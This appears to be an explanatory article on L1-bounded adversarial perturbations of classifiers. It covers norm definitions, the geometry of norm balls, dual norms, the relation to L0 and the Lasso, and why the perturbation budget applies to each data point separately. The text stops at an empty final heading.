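# L1-bounded adversarial perturbations: what the limit means and why it applies to each data point

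## What it means for an attack to be L1-bounded

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model slightly alters an input to make the model give a wrong answer. The alteration has to be small, since anyone can change a model's answer by replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. Researchers therefore fix in advance how much an attacker may change. One way to measure the change is the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the numbers that make up the input. An attack is L1-bounded, with budget ε (epsilon), if that sum is at most ε for every input in the data set. The limit applies to each input separately, so an attacker can't use budget left over from one image on another.

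### Classifiers and perturbations

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. The input is a vector, an ordered list of d numbers called coordinates. In a grey image, each coordinate gives the brightness of one pixel; a colour image has three coordinates per pixel, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually scale the coordinates to run from 0 to 1, and this interval is the valid range. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard data set of colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 pixels square, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

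A perturbation δ (delta) is a vector of changes, one for each coordinate, and the altered input is x + δ. If δ is small enough and f(x + δ) differs from the correct label y, x + δ is an adversarial example. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that changes too slight for a person to notice could make neural networks mislabel images. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

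These perturbations are very different from random noise. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of valid pixel values, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations computed for particular networks, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, reduced those networks' accuracy on the altered digits to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case". The worst case can be far too rare for random trials to find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

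### Three ways to measure a perturbation

A norm turns a vector into a single number for its size. The norms in this field mostly belong to one family, with a parameter p of at least 1:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. With p = 2, it gives the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squares. As p grows without limit, the coordinate with the largest absolute value outweighs the others, and the result approaches that value, which is the L-infinity norm.

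The L1 norm is also called the Manhattan norm, after the borough's street grid. A taxi going to a corner three blocks east and four blocks north cannot cut diagonally through the blocks, so it has to drive seven blocks, which is the L1 distance. The straight-line distance (L2) is five blocks, and the longer of the two legs (L-infinity) is four.

Take an input with four coordinates and the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.05), with a budget of 0.4.

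| Norm | Calculation | Size of δ | Within a budget of 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.05 | 0.45 | No |
| L2 | √(0.09 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.0025) | about 0.32 | Yes |
| L-infinity | largest of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.05 | 0.3 | Yes |

The same change exceeds the budget in L1 but not in the other two norms, so a budget must specify its norm. Without the absolute values, the decrease of 0.1 would cancel part of the increase of 0.3, and the sum would be only 0.25. If the attacker leaves the last coordinate unchanged, the perturbation becomes (0.3, −0.1, 0, 0). Its L1 norm is exactly 0.4, which is allowed because the norm may equal the budget.

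The ball of radius ε around x is the set of all points within distance ε of x. In two dimensions, the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) describes the L1 limit as a shared budget that the attacker may spread unevenly over the input, whereas an L-infinity limit applies to each coordinate independently. In the example, changing the first coordinate by 0.3 leaves only 0.1 for the other three. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.4, the attacker could change all four coordinates by 0.4 each, and the gap between the norms widens as the number of coordinates grows.

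### The bound on the attack and the robustness of the model

Carlini and colleagues define a threat model broadly, as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that nobody can test a claim of robustness without one. In work on norm-bounded attacks, the norm, the budget and the valid range usually specify the attacker's capabilities. This work usually assumes that the attacker can see everything inside the model.

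The definition of a bounded attack can now be exact. An attack is a map A that takes each input x to an altered input A(x), so the perturbation at x is δ = A(x) − x. The attack is L1-bounded with budget ε if

‖A(x) − x‖₁ ≤ ε for every x in the data set.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses ε = 12, a common budget for CIFAR-10. Changing one coordinate from 0 to 1 uses 1 unit of the budget, so a budget of 12 allows twelve such changes. Spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates, it allows a change of about 0.004 to each, roughly one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The standard budgets for the other norms are much smaller numbers, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 (about 0.03) for L-infinity. Researchers try to choose budgets small enough that no allowed change alters what the picture shows.

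Comparing L1 budgets across papers can mislead readers if the papers use different coordinate scales or if one limits the mean instead of the sum. An L1 budget of 12 on the 0-to-1 scale is 3,060 on the 0-to-255 scale. Shirian and Vadaei set a "mean-L1 budget" of 4/255, which limits ‖δ‖₁ divided by the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is an ordinary L1 budget of about 48. They take the mean over the coordinates of a single image, and every image still has to satisfy the limit by itself.

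It is easy to confuse the bound on an attack with the robustness of a model, because both definitions contain the words "for every". The bound runs over data points: for every x, the one change that A makes to x has an L1 norm of at most ε. This is a statement about sizes, and one could check it without ever running the classifier. Robustness runs over perturbations at a fixed data point. A model f is robust at x, with correct label y, if

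f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε that keeps x + δ in the valid range.

A model is robust at a data point if no allowed change to that point causes an error. A procedure that returns every image unchanged is L1-bounded for any budget, even zero, but its failure to cause new errors is not evidence that the model is robust.

Checking that an attack is bounded takes one subtraction and one sum per image, and a single image that moved too far shows that the attack is not bounded. Confirming that a model is robust at a point is much harder because it requires ruling out infinitely many perturbations, although a single allowed perturbation that causes an error shows that the model is not robust there. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, notes that computing the exact share of points at which a model withstands every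 perturbation in a norm ball is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the network grows.

### Success and robust accuracy

Croce and colleagues call a perturbation successful only if it causes an error and belongs to the allowed set. Suppose that (0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.05) changes a classifier's correct prediction of "truck" to "cat". Its L1 norm is 0.45, so it is not successful under an L1 budget of 0.4. The smaller perturbation (0.3, −0.1, 0, 0) is within the budget, but it succeeds only if the classifier also gets that input wrong.

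Carlini and colleagues apply the same standard to research on defences. If the designers of a defence claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack refutes that claim only if its changes have an L2 norm of at most 1.5. Adversarial examples with an L-infinity norm below 0.1 may be worth knowing about, but they do not break the defence unless they also meet the L2 limit.

The attack success rate is the share of initially correct data points for which an attack finds an allowed perturbation that causes an error. Restricting the rate to these points excludes mistakes the model was already making. Usage varies, so the denominator needs checking. Carlini and colleagues point out that some papers count any change of label, whether or not the model was initially right, and papers on targeted attacks may count only the inputs that end up with the target label.

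A model's robust accuracy is the fraction of data points at which it is robust, meaning that no allowed perturbation causes an error. A point that the model misclassifies without any perturbation counts as not robust, because the perturbation that changes nothing is always allowed. A point also counts as not robust whether one allowed perturbation in a billion causes an error or most of them do.

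Since nobody can try every perturbation, researchers run an attack and count the points the model still classifies correctly. This count gives an upper estimate of the model's robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026), an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 9,497 of 10,000 test images correctly. With an L1 budget of 4, a strong attack succeeded on 96.04% of those, which leaves about 376 images, so the model's robust accuracy is at most about 3.8%. Against a network trained to resist L1 attacks, the success rate at the same budget was 8.65%.

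Theorists often replace the ones and zeros with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines robust risk by taking the largest loss in the ball around each data point separately, then averaging those losses over the data. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial risk the same way.

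Carlini and colleagues also describe a measure that doesn't depend on a budget, the average distance from a data point to its nearest adversarial example. This average can exceed an attacker's budget even when most of the points can be attacked within it. Suppose three images have their nearest adversarial examples at L1 distances of 2, 10 and 30. The average is 14, but an attacker with a budget of 12 can find adversarial examples for two of the three images, so robust accuracy is one third.

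### How the L1 norm came into use

Research on deliberately fooling classifiers goes back at least to 2004, but the early work on neural networks used norms other than L1. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm, and Goodfellow and colleagues favoured L-infinity. In 2017, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Carlini and Wagner, listed three widely used measures, L2, L-infinity and L0 (the number of coordinates changed), but not L1. *EAD*, by Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), established L1 as a serious option by introducing the elastic-net attack. L1 versions of Goodfellow and colleagues' gradient method already existed, but the elastic-net attack found much smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its successful perturbations had an average L1 norm of about 69, against 526 for the iterated gradient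 method. The attack penalises L1 size and squared L2 size but sets no fixed limit for each image, so its results are reported as average sizes. Croce and Hein later developed a strong attack that works within a fixed L1 budget and combined it with others into a standard test, L1-AutoAttack. L1 is still less common, and in 2025 Barsbey and colleagues described L2 and L-infinity as the usual norms.

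## How an L1 limit differs from L2 and L-infinity limits

L1, L2 and L-infinity limits give the set of allowed perturbations different shapes as well as different sizes. An L1 limit lets an attacker make large changes to a few coordinates or tiny changes to many. An L-infinity limit allows small changes to every coordinate at once but no large change to any of them. An L2 limit falls between the two. Because the shapes differ, comparing the ε values of limits in different norms does not show which limit is looser.

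### The shapes of the three balls

In two dimensions, the L1 ball is a diamond, the L2 ball is a disc and the L-infinity ball is a square. When all three have the same centre and radius ε, the diamond fits inside the disc, which fits inside the square. Their boundaries meet at four points, where one coordinate changes by the full ε and the other doesn't change. The boundaries are furthest apart along the diagonals, where both coordinates change by the same amount. There, the L1 limit allows a change of ε/2 to each coordinate, the L2 limit about 0.71ε and the L-infinity limit the full ε.

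In three dimensions, the L1 ball is an octahedron, a solid with eight triangular faces and six corners. The L2 ball is a solid sphere, and the L-infinity ball is a cube. With ε = 1, their volumes are about 1.33, 4.19 and 8, so the octahedron fills one sixth of the cube. In d dimensions it fills 1/d! of the cube, which is less than one part in three million when d = 10.

The three limits favour different kinds of perturbation, as the corners of their balls show. An L1 ball in d dimensions has 2d corners, two on each axis, and at each of them one coordinate has changed by the full amount allowed while the others have not changed. The L-infinity ball is a cube with 2ᵈ corners, and at each of them every coordinate has changed by the full ε. The L2 ball has no corners and extends equally far in every direction.

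### Converting one norm into another

For any perturbation δ with d coordinates, the three norms satisfy a chain of inequalities:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d ‖δ‖∞

The first inequality holds because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest coordinate. The second holds because squaring the L1 norm gives the sum of squares plus products of absolute values, none of which is negative. Both become equalities when the perturbation changes only one coordinate.

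The third inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a given L2 norm, the sum of absolute values is largest when all the coordinates have the same absolute value. The fourth follows because d squares, none larger than ‖δ‖∞², add up to at most d‖δ‖∞². Both become equalities when all the coordinates have the same absolute value. For the earlier example δ = (0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.05), the chain is 0.3 ≤ 0.32 ≤ 0.45 ≤ 0.64 ≤ 1.2.

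The factor √d is only 2 in that example, but it is about 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 therefore allows an L1 norm of up to 0.5 × 55.4, or about 27.7. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L1 norm of up to 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. Both figures are well above the usual L1 budget of 12, but the L1 limit allows some changes that the other two forbid, such as changing twelve coordinates across their whole range.

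The table gives three perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image, each of which satisfies only one of the usual limits.

| Perturbation | L1 norm (limit 12) | L2 norm (limit 0.5) | L-infinity norm (limit about 0.031) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve coordinates change by 0.5 each | 6, allowed | 1.73 | 0.5 |
| One coordinate changes by 0.3 and the rest by 0.007 each | 21.8 | 0.49, allowed | 0.3 |
| Every coordinate changes by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031, allowed |

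All three perturbations are possible for any image, because a coordinate between 0 and 1 can always move by at least 0.5 in one direction. So none of the three standard sets contains another.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, give a general test. For two norms with p < q, neither ball contains the other if

ε_q < ε_p < d^(1/p − 1/q) × ε_q

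On CIFAR-10, an L1 budget passes this test against the usual L2 ball if it lies between 0.5 and 27.7, and against the usual L-infinity ball if it lies between 0.031 and 96.4. A budget of 12 passes both. In their experiments with normally trained networks and the budgets they chose, none of the adversarial examples that an L1 attack found lay in the L-infinity ball, and none that an L-infinity attack found lay in the L1 ball.

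### The worst case for a linear score

A linear classifier shows how the shape of the ball affects an attack. It chooses between two labels according to the sign of the score w·x + b, where w contains a weight for each coordinate and b is a constant. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d, whatever the input is. In the worst case, the attacker makes this sum as large as the budget allows.

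Under an L1 limit, the calculation takes one line:

w·δ ≤ |w₁||δ₁| + … + |w_d||δ_d| ≤ (largest |wᵢ|) × (|δ₁| + … + |δ_d|) ≤ ε‖w‖∞

The attacker reaches this bound by changing only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, by the full ε. More generally, Zhao uses Hölder's inequality to show that the largest change in the score is ε times the dual norm of w. If the limit is on the Lp norm, the dual norm is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of L1 is therefore L-infinity, the dual of L-infinity is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

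This example uses w = (4, −2, 1, 1) and ε = 0.5, with an attacker who wants to raise the score. It ignores the valid range for now.

| Limit on δ | Dual norm of w | Best perturbation | Rise in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L-infinity: 4 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 2.0 |
| L2 | L2: √22, about 4.69 | about (0.43, −0.21, 0.11, 0.11) | about 2.35 |
| L-infinity | L1: 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4.0 |

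Under the L1 limit, the best attack changes only one coordinate because each unit of change to one coordinate leaves one unit less for the others. A unit of change raises the score by 4 in the first coordinate and by only 2 in the second. If the attacker moves 0.1 of the change from the first to the second, the rise in the score falls from 2.0 to 1.8. If two coordinates tie for the largest weight, any split of the budget between them works equally well. Under the L-infinity limit, changing one coordinate takes nothing away from the others, so the attacker changes all of them as far as possible. Under the L2 limit, the amount of budget a change uses grows with the square of the change, so the attacker does best by changing the coordinates in proportion to their weights.

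Whether the attack succeeds depends on how far the score is from zero. If the score starts at −3, the attacker has to raise it by at least 3 to change the label. With a budget of 0.5, only the L-infinity attacker can do this. Dividing 3 by each dual norm gives the distance from the input to the boundary between the labels, which is 0.75 in L1, about 0.64 in L2 and 0.375 in L-infinity.

At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the L-infinity attacker can change the score most when many small weights add up, and the L1 attacker can change it most when a few weights are large. If all 3,072 weights have an absolute value of 0.01, the L-infinity attacker can change the score by about 0.96, the L2 attacker by 0.28 and the L1 attacker by only 0.12. If one weight is 1 and the rest are zero, the L-infinity attacker can change the score by only 0.03 and the L2 attacker by up to 0.5. The L1 attacker can change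 it by up to 1, because the L1 budget is large enough to move that coordinate to the edge of its range.

The valid range makes the best L1 perturbation less concentrated. Croce and Hein showed in *Mind the Box* that the attacker should push the coordinate with the largest absolute weight to the edge of its range, then do the same with the next largest, and so on until the budget is used up. In the example above, suppose the first coordinate starts at 0.8. It can rise by only 0.2, which leaves 0.3 of the budget for lowering the second coordinate. If the second coordinate can fall by that much, the score rises by 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 instead of 2.0. Since no coordinate can change by more than 1, using a full budget of 12 requires changing at least twelve coordinates. Neural networks are not linear, so the concentration of L1 perturbations in practice has to be measured, as Shirian and colleagues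 did.

Dual norms also show how the three limits interact. Suppose a linear classifier's score has absolute value m, and the classifier resists both the L1 attacker with a budget of 12 and the L-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255. Its largest absolute weight must then be below m/12, and its absolute weights must add up to less than m ÷ (8/255). The sum of the squared weights is at most the product of these two quantities. The L2 distance to the boundary is therefore greater than √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61, so the classifier also resists the usual L2 attacker.

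For classifiers in general, resisting the L1 and L-infinity attackers guarantees much less than it does for linear ones. A formula in Croce and Hein's 2019 paper implies that the two balls together cover every L2 perturbation only up to a size of about 0.22. A perturbation just larger than that can exceed both limits by changing one coordinate by slightly more than 8/255 and spreading the rest of the change over the others. Neural networks behave linearly only in small regions, so they fall between linear classifiers and classifiers in general. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) nevertheless bases a training method on the linear result, using L1 and L-infinity attacks to gain resistance to attacks in the norms between them.

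### L1 and L0

L0, not L1, counts the coordinates that a perturbation changes, although people often describe L1 attacks as sparse, meaning that they change few coordinates. L0 ignores how far each coordinate moves, so a change of 0.01 counts as much as a change of 1. It is usually called a norm but isn't a true one, because halving a perturbation leaves its L0 count the same, whereas a true norm such as L1 would halve.

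| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | L0 count | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate changes by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Twelve coordinates change by 0.5 each | 12 | 6 |
| All 3,072 coordinates change by 1/256 | 3,072 | 12 |

If every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, changing at most twelve coordinates gives an L1 norm of at most 12. So an L1 budget of 12 allows every perturbation that an L0 limit of 12 coordinates allows, and many more, including the last one in the table. For colour images, this comparison depends on whether the L0 limit counts coordinates or pixels. Changing one pixel may alter its red, green and blue values, so twelve pixels can use up to 36 units of L1 budget.

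The L1 ball also differs from the L0 set in being convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If an attacker may change only one of two coordinates, the perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are allowed, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is not, because it changes both coordinates. All three have an L1 norm of 1, so an L1 limit of 1 allows them all. Many methods for attacking models and for proving their robustness rely on convexity.

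In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) worked out exactly how the two sets are related by finding the convex hull of the L0 set, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. If every coordinate of the input lies in the middle of its range, and distances are scaled so that either end is at distance 1, the hull is the part of an L1 ball that lies within the valid range. For other inputs, the L1 ball has to be stretched unevenly, because each change is measured as a fraction of the distance to the end of the range in that direction. For example, if a coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 and its value is 0.7, lowering it to 0.3 uses 0.4 of the 1.7 available below it, which counts as a distance of about 0.24.

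An L1 ball can still be a poor substitute for an L0 limit, even though Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved that the stretched L1 ball and the hull have almost the same volume when there are many coordinates. With the earlier weights (4, −2, 1, 1), suppose each coordinate can move by 1 in the direction that raises the score. An attacker who may change two coordinates can raise the score by 4 + 2 = 6. In an L1 ball of radius 2 with no valid range, the attacker can move the first coordinate by 2 and raise the score by 8. The extra volume is tiny, but it lies at the sharp corners, where a linear score takes its largest values. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the exact calculation to an existing program that verifies robustness to changes in a few pixels, and the program ran about three times as fast on average on its hardest test problems.

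### Where the cost of a change adds up

An L1 limit is a natural choice if an attacker pays for each change in proportion to its size and the payments add up. Suppose an attacker pays $3 to alter one feature of an input and $4 to alter another. The total is $7, which is the L1 norm of the two payments. Their L2 norm is $5, and their L-infinity norm is $4.

Such costs often arise with tabular data, where each input is a row of features such as a person's age, salary and marital status. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso studied attacks on detectors of fraud and fake accounts in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022). In one case, the operator of a fake Twitter account buys likes, retweets and an older account on illegal markets to make the account look human. The researchers assume that the total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature.

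The ordinary L1 norm still fits such data badly, because it counts a one-unit change in any feature equally. If a like costs one cent and an extra year of account age costs $5, buying 100 likes and two years costs $11. The unweighted L1 norm of this change is 102, nearly all of it from the likes, which cost only $1. Raising a value may also cost more than lowering it. Some features are categorical, such as whether a payment came from an Android phone or an iPhone, and have no natural distance between their values.

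Kireev and colleagues address these problems by training with a weighted L1 distance. For a numerical feature, they multiply the change by a price per unit, with one price for increases and another for decreases. For a categorical feature, they use a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current value. Moving from the second of four values to the third changes (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0), which has an L1 norm of 2. They halve this norm and multiply it by the price of the cheapest change to that feature. The weighted distance never exceeds the real cost, so the set of inputs used in training includes every change the attacker could afford.

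If changing a feature takes an attacker the same effort however large the change, the number of changed features (L0) is a better measure than L1. Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 for features that are either 0 or 1, although the L1 norm and the L0 count are equal for such data. An L-infinity limit is useless there, because a limit below 1 forbids every change and a limit of 1 allows all of them. L-infinity fits better when each coordinate has its own tolerance, as when every sensor in a device may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. In malware detection, Carlini and colleagues point out, the altered program only has to remain harmful and escape detection, so an attacker may not need to keep the change small in any norm.

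### Do norms measure what matters?

Researchers first adopted norm limits for images to keep perturbations too slight for people to notice. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm can do this. They recruited 68 people online and analysed the answers of the 42 who passed every attention check. Participants looked at photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice a difference.

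The L1 norm doesn't match human perception, because barely noticeable changes to the same photograph can have very different L1 norms depending on their pattern. For the panda photograph, the median L1 norm of such changes was 1,068,581 on the 0-to-255 scale when they followed the pattern of a standard gradient attack, but only 8,928 when they affected 96 scattered pixels. The first figure is an average change of about 4 brightness steps in each of 268,203 coordinates, and the second is 31 steps in each of 288. An L1 limit strict enough to keep scattered dots from being noticed would also forbid many spread-out changes that people can't see.

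Sen and colleagues also changed the red values of 288 pixels in the cat photograph by equal amounts, choosing either scattered pixels or pixels around the eyes. Two such perturbations of equal strength have the same size in every Lp norm, because the norm doesn't depend on where the changed pixels are. Participants noticed the changes around the eyes at a median strength of 37 steps and the scattered ones only at 62, a difference that no Lp norm can account for. The norm with p = 3 matched their judgements best overall, though it still varied widely. Three photographs are too few to establish which measure is best, but they are enough to refute the claim that one norm works for every image.

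*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports a smaller experiment in which twenty people picked the altered images that looked most like an original. Their ranking differed from the ranking by L1 distance. Norms can also greatly overstate a change. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that moving or turning a picture slightly can change its pixel values a great deal and still leave it looking realistic. Some researchers therefore measure visual similarity separately. Shirian and colleagues compare images with two measures learned by neural networks. They take a lower score to mean less measured distortion, but don't conclude that people would fail to see the change.

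Even a norm that matched perception better might not describe real attackers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports finding no real-world case in which an attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. Someone uploading a forbidden picture may not care whether the edits are visible. According to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), critics consider norm limits too narrow because real attackers do not have to stay inside a small ball, and too generous because they assume an attacker who can set every input value at will.

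Mangal and colleagues defend norm limits as a minimum requirement for using models where security matters. They argue that nobody can formally define "means the same to a person", whereas a computer can check a norm instantly. That makes a claim of robustness testable. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails such a test would almost certainly not withstand realistic attacks, though they accept that passing does not show that it would.

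This defence is strongest for images, when the budget is too small for any allowed change to alter what the picture shows. A model that mislabels the changed image is wrong whether or not a real attacker would have chosen that perturbation. For tabular data, the argument depends on which changes are possible. A norm ball may contain impossible inputs, such as a payment of a negative amount or a phone that is half Android and half iPhone. Attackers can't exploit a fraud detector that fails the test only on such inputs.

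## Why the limit is set for each data point

An L1-bounded attack must stay within ε on each data point because the limit is meant to keep the original label correct for each altered input, and whether the label is still correct depends on that input alone. Attackers also usually control only the input they submit. If the limit applied to the average change over the data set, an attacker could change some images by less than ε and others by more, and the same model could then perform far worse at the same ε.

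### Four ways to limit changes to a data set

Suppose an attacker alters n data points, and δᵢ is the perturbation of point i. Stacking the perturbations gives a table with one row for each data point and one column for each coordinate, or feature. Researchers have limited such tables in four ways.

| Limit | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | All rows are the same vector δ, with ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε | One change has to work on every data point |
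| Pointwise | ‖δᵢ‖₁ ≤ ε for every row i | Each data point has its own budget of ε |
| Average | (‖δ₁‖₁ + … + ‖δₙ‖₁)/n ≤ ε | All data points draw on one total of nε |
| Feature-wise | Column j has a norm of at most cⱼ, for every j | Each feature has its own budget, which the data points share |

A shared perturbation within ε satisfies the pointwise limit, and any set of perturbations within the pointwise limit satisfies the average limit. The reverse is false. For example, changing one image by 20 and another by 4 satisfies an average limit of 12, but the change of 20 breaks a pointwise limit of 12.

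Shared perturbations are usually called universal adversarial perturbations. The attacker computes one in advance and adds it to inputs they have never seen. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) tests a defence against them. With ε = 15/255, shared perturbations meant to produce a chosen label succeeded 91.3% of the time on average against the original network and 11.5% after the defence modified it. With ε = 5/255, they succeeded less than 1% of the time against the modified network. Perturbations computed separately for each image could still do much better, because the attacker then has far more options.

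### Limits on features and the Lasso

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, studied the feature-wise limit in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Let A be the data table, b the vector of correct answers and w the vector of weights, so that b − Aw contains the prediction errors. An opponent adds a table of changes Δ to A, and column j of Δ may have an L2 norm of at most cⱼ. The best weights against this opponent minimise

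max over Δ of ‖b − (A + Δ)w‖₂

Xu and colleagues proved that, for any w, this worst case equals

‖b − Aw‖₂ + c₁|w₁| + c₂|w₂| + … + c_m|w_m|

Changing column j moves the vector of errors by wⱼ times the change, a distance of at most cⱼ|wⱼ|. Changing all the columns can therefore lengthen the vector by at most the sum of these distances. The opponent reaches this bound by making the largest allowed change to each column, parallel to the vector of errors, with the sign that lengthens the vector.

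If every feature has the same budget c, the added term is c‖w‖₁. This is the penalty in the Lasso, a regression method Tibshirani introduced in 1996 that tends to set many weights to exactly zero. The usual Lasso squares the error term, but this only changes the value of c. Textbooks such as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) now cover the equivalence.

The L1 norm in the Lasso measures the model's weights, whereas a pointwise L1 limit applies to changes in the data and leads to a different penalty. By the dual-norm calculation, an attacker who can change each row by at most ε in L1 norm can shift each prediction by up to ε‖w‖∞, so the sum of the absolute errors over n rows can rise by nε‖w‖∞. This penalty depends only on the largest absolute weight. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) proves equivalences of this kind for row-wise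 limits when the model minimises the sum or the maximum of the absolute errors.

The two penalties can lead to different models. If two features are identical, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions and the same Lasso penalty, but the second halves the largest effect an L1-bounded change can have. The Lasso alone is therefore not a defence against L1-bounded attacks.

According to Xu and colleagues, feature-wise limits suit data in which a noisy processing step has distorted each feature by a known or bounded amount. These limits do little to protect any one data point, because the opponent may apply all the change allowed for a feature to that point.

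### Four data points and a budget of 12

Suppose a model labels four images correctly, and the smallest changes that make it misclassify them have L1 norms of 2, 6, 14 and 30. The limit is 12.

| Limit of 12 | What the attacker may spend | Images misclassified | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 12 on each image | 2 (those needing 2 and 6) | 50% |
| Average | 48 in total | 3 (for example, those needing 2, 6 and 14) | 25% |

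Under the average limit, the attacker uses 10 less than the average on the first image and 6 less on the second, and puts 2 of the unused 16 toward the third. Causing errors on these three images, which need the smallest changes, takes 22 in total. The remaining 26 is not quite enough for the fourth. A shared perturbation could cause at most two errors, and only if the same change worked on both the first and second images.

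In the table, each image is either altered or left alone. The theory of average limits also lets the attacker split a data point's probability mass, altering the image only some of the time. The remaining 26 units are then enough to alter the fourth image 26/30 of the time, and robust accuracy falls to about 3.3%. In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020), Ho-Nguyen and Wright showed that finding the worst error rate under an average limit is a fractional knapsack problem, like filling a bag with the most valuable goods when one may take part of an item. The attacker solves it by causing the errors that need the smallest perturbations first. At most one point needs splitting, so splitting has a large effect with four images and a negligible one with 10,000.

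### Reasons for a separate limit

Researchers set the limit for an image so that no allowed change alters what the picture shows. A limit on the average change across images can't ensure this. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and an average limit of 12, the attacker has 120,000 units to distribute. Replacing an entire image uses at most 3,072, so the attacker could swap 39 photographs for different ones and leave the other 9,961 unchanged. If a picture of a dog becomes a picture of a cat and the model labels it "cat", the test records an error even though the label is correct. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases by counting a perturbation as adversarial only if the altered input keeps its true label.

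The pointwise limit also matches what most attackers can do once a model is in use. Someone who uploads a forbidden picture controls that picture but not other people's uploads. Even a person who uploads a hundred pictures gains nothing by leaving some unchanged, because a filter that examines each picture separately is no more likely to accept the others. A limit on the total is a better description when the budget stands for money, because a fraudster with a fixed sum for many fake accounts can spend more on some than on others.

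A third reason is computational. Under a pointwise limit, the choice of one perturbation places no restriction on the others, so the worst case for the data set is the average of the worst cases for its points:

max over δ₁, …, δₙ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) = (1/n) Σ [max over δᵢ of ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)]

Here ℓ is the loss, and each perturbation δᵢ has an L1 norm of at most ε. Because each image has its own limit, an evaluator can attack the images in any order or on different machines, and can stop attacking an image after the first success. Under an average limit, the attacker must compare images to decide how to divide the total perturbation among them to raise the loss most.

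Finally, the pointwise result for one image doesn't depend on which other images are in the test set. In the example, an attacker with a total of 48 units can make the model misclassify any three of the four images except those that need 6, 14 and 30, which together need 50. So there is no fixed answer to whether the model resists the attack on the fourth image. Adding a fifth image that the model already gets wrong raises the total to 60 units. The attacker can leave that image unchanged and use 52 units to make the same model misclassify the other four, so it gets all five wrong. Under the pointwise limit, the model still resists the attack on the images that need 14 and 30.

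### Why an average limit makes the attacker stronger

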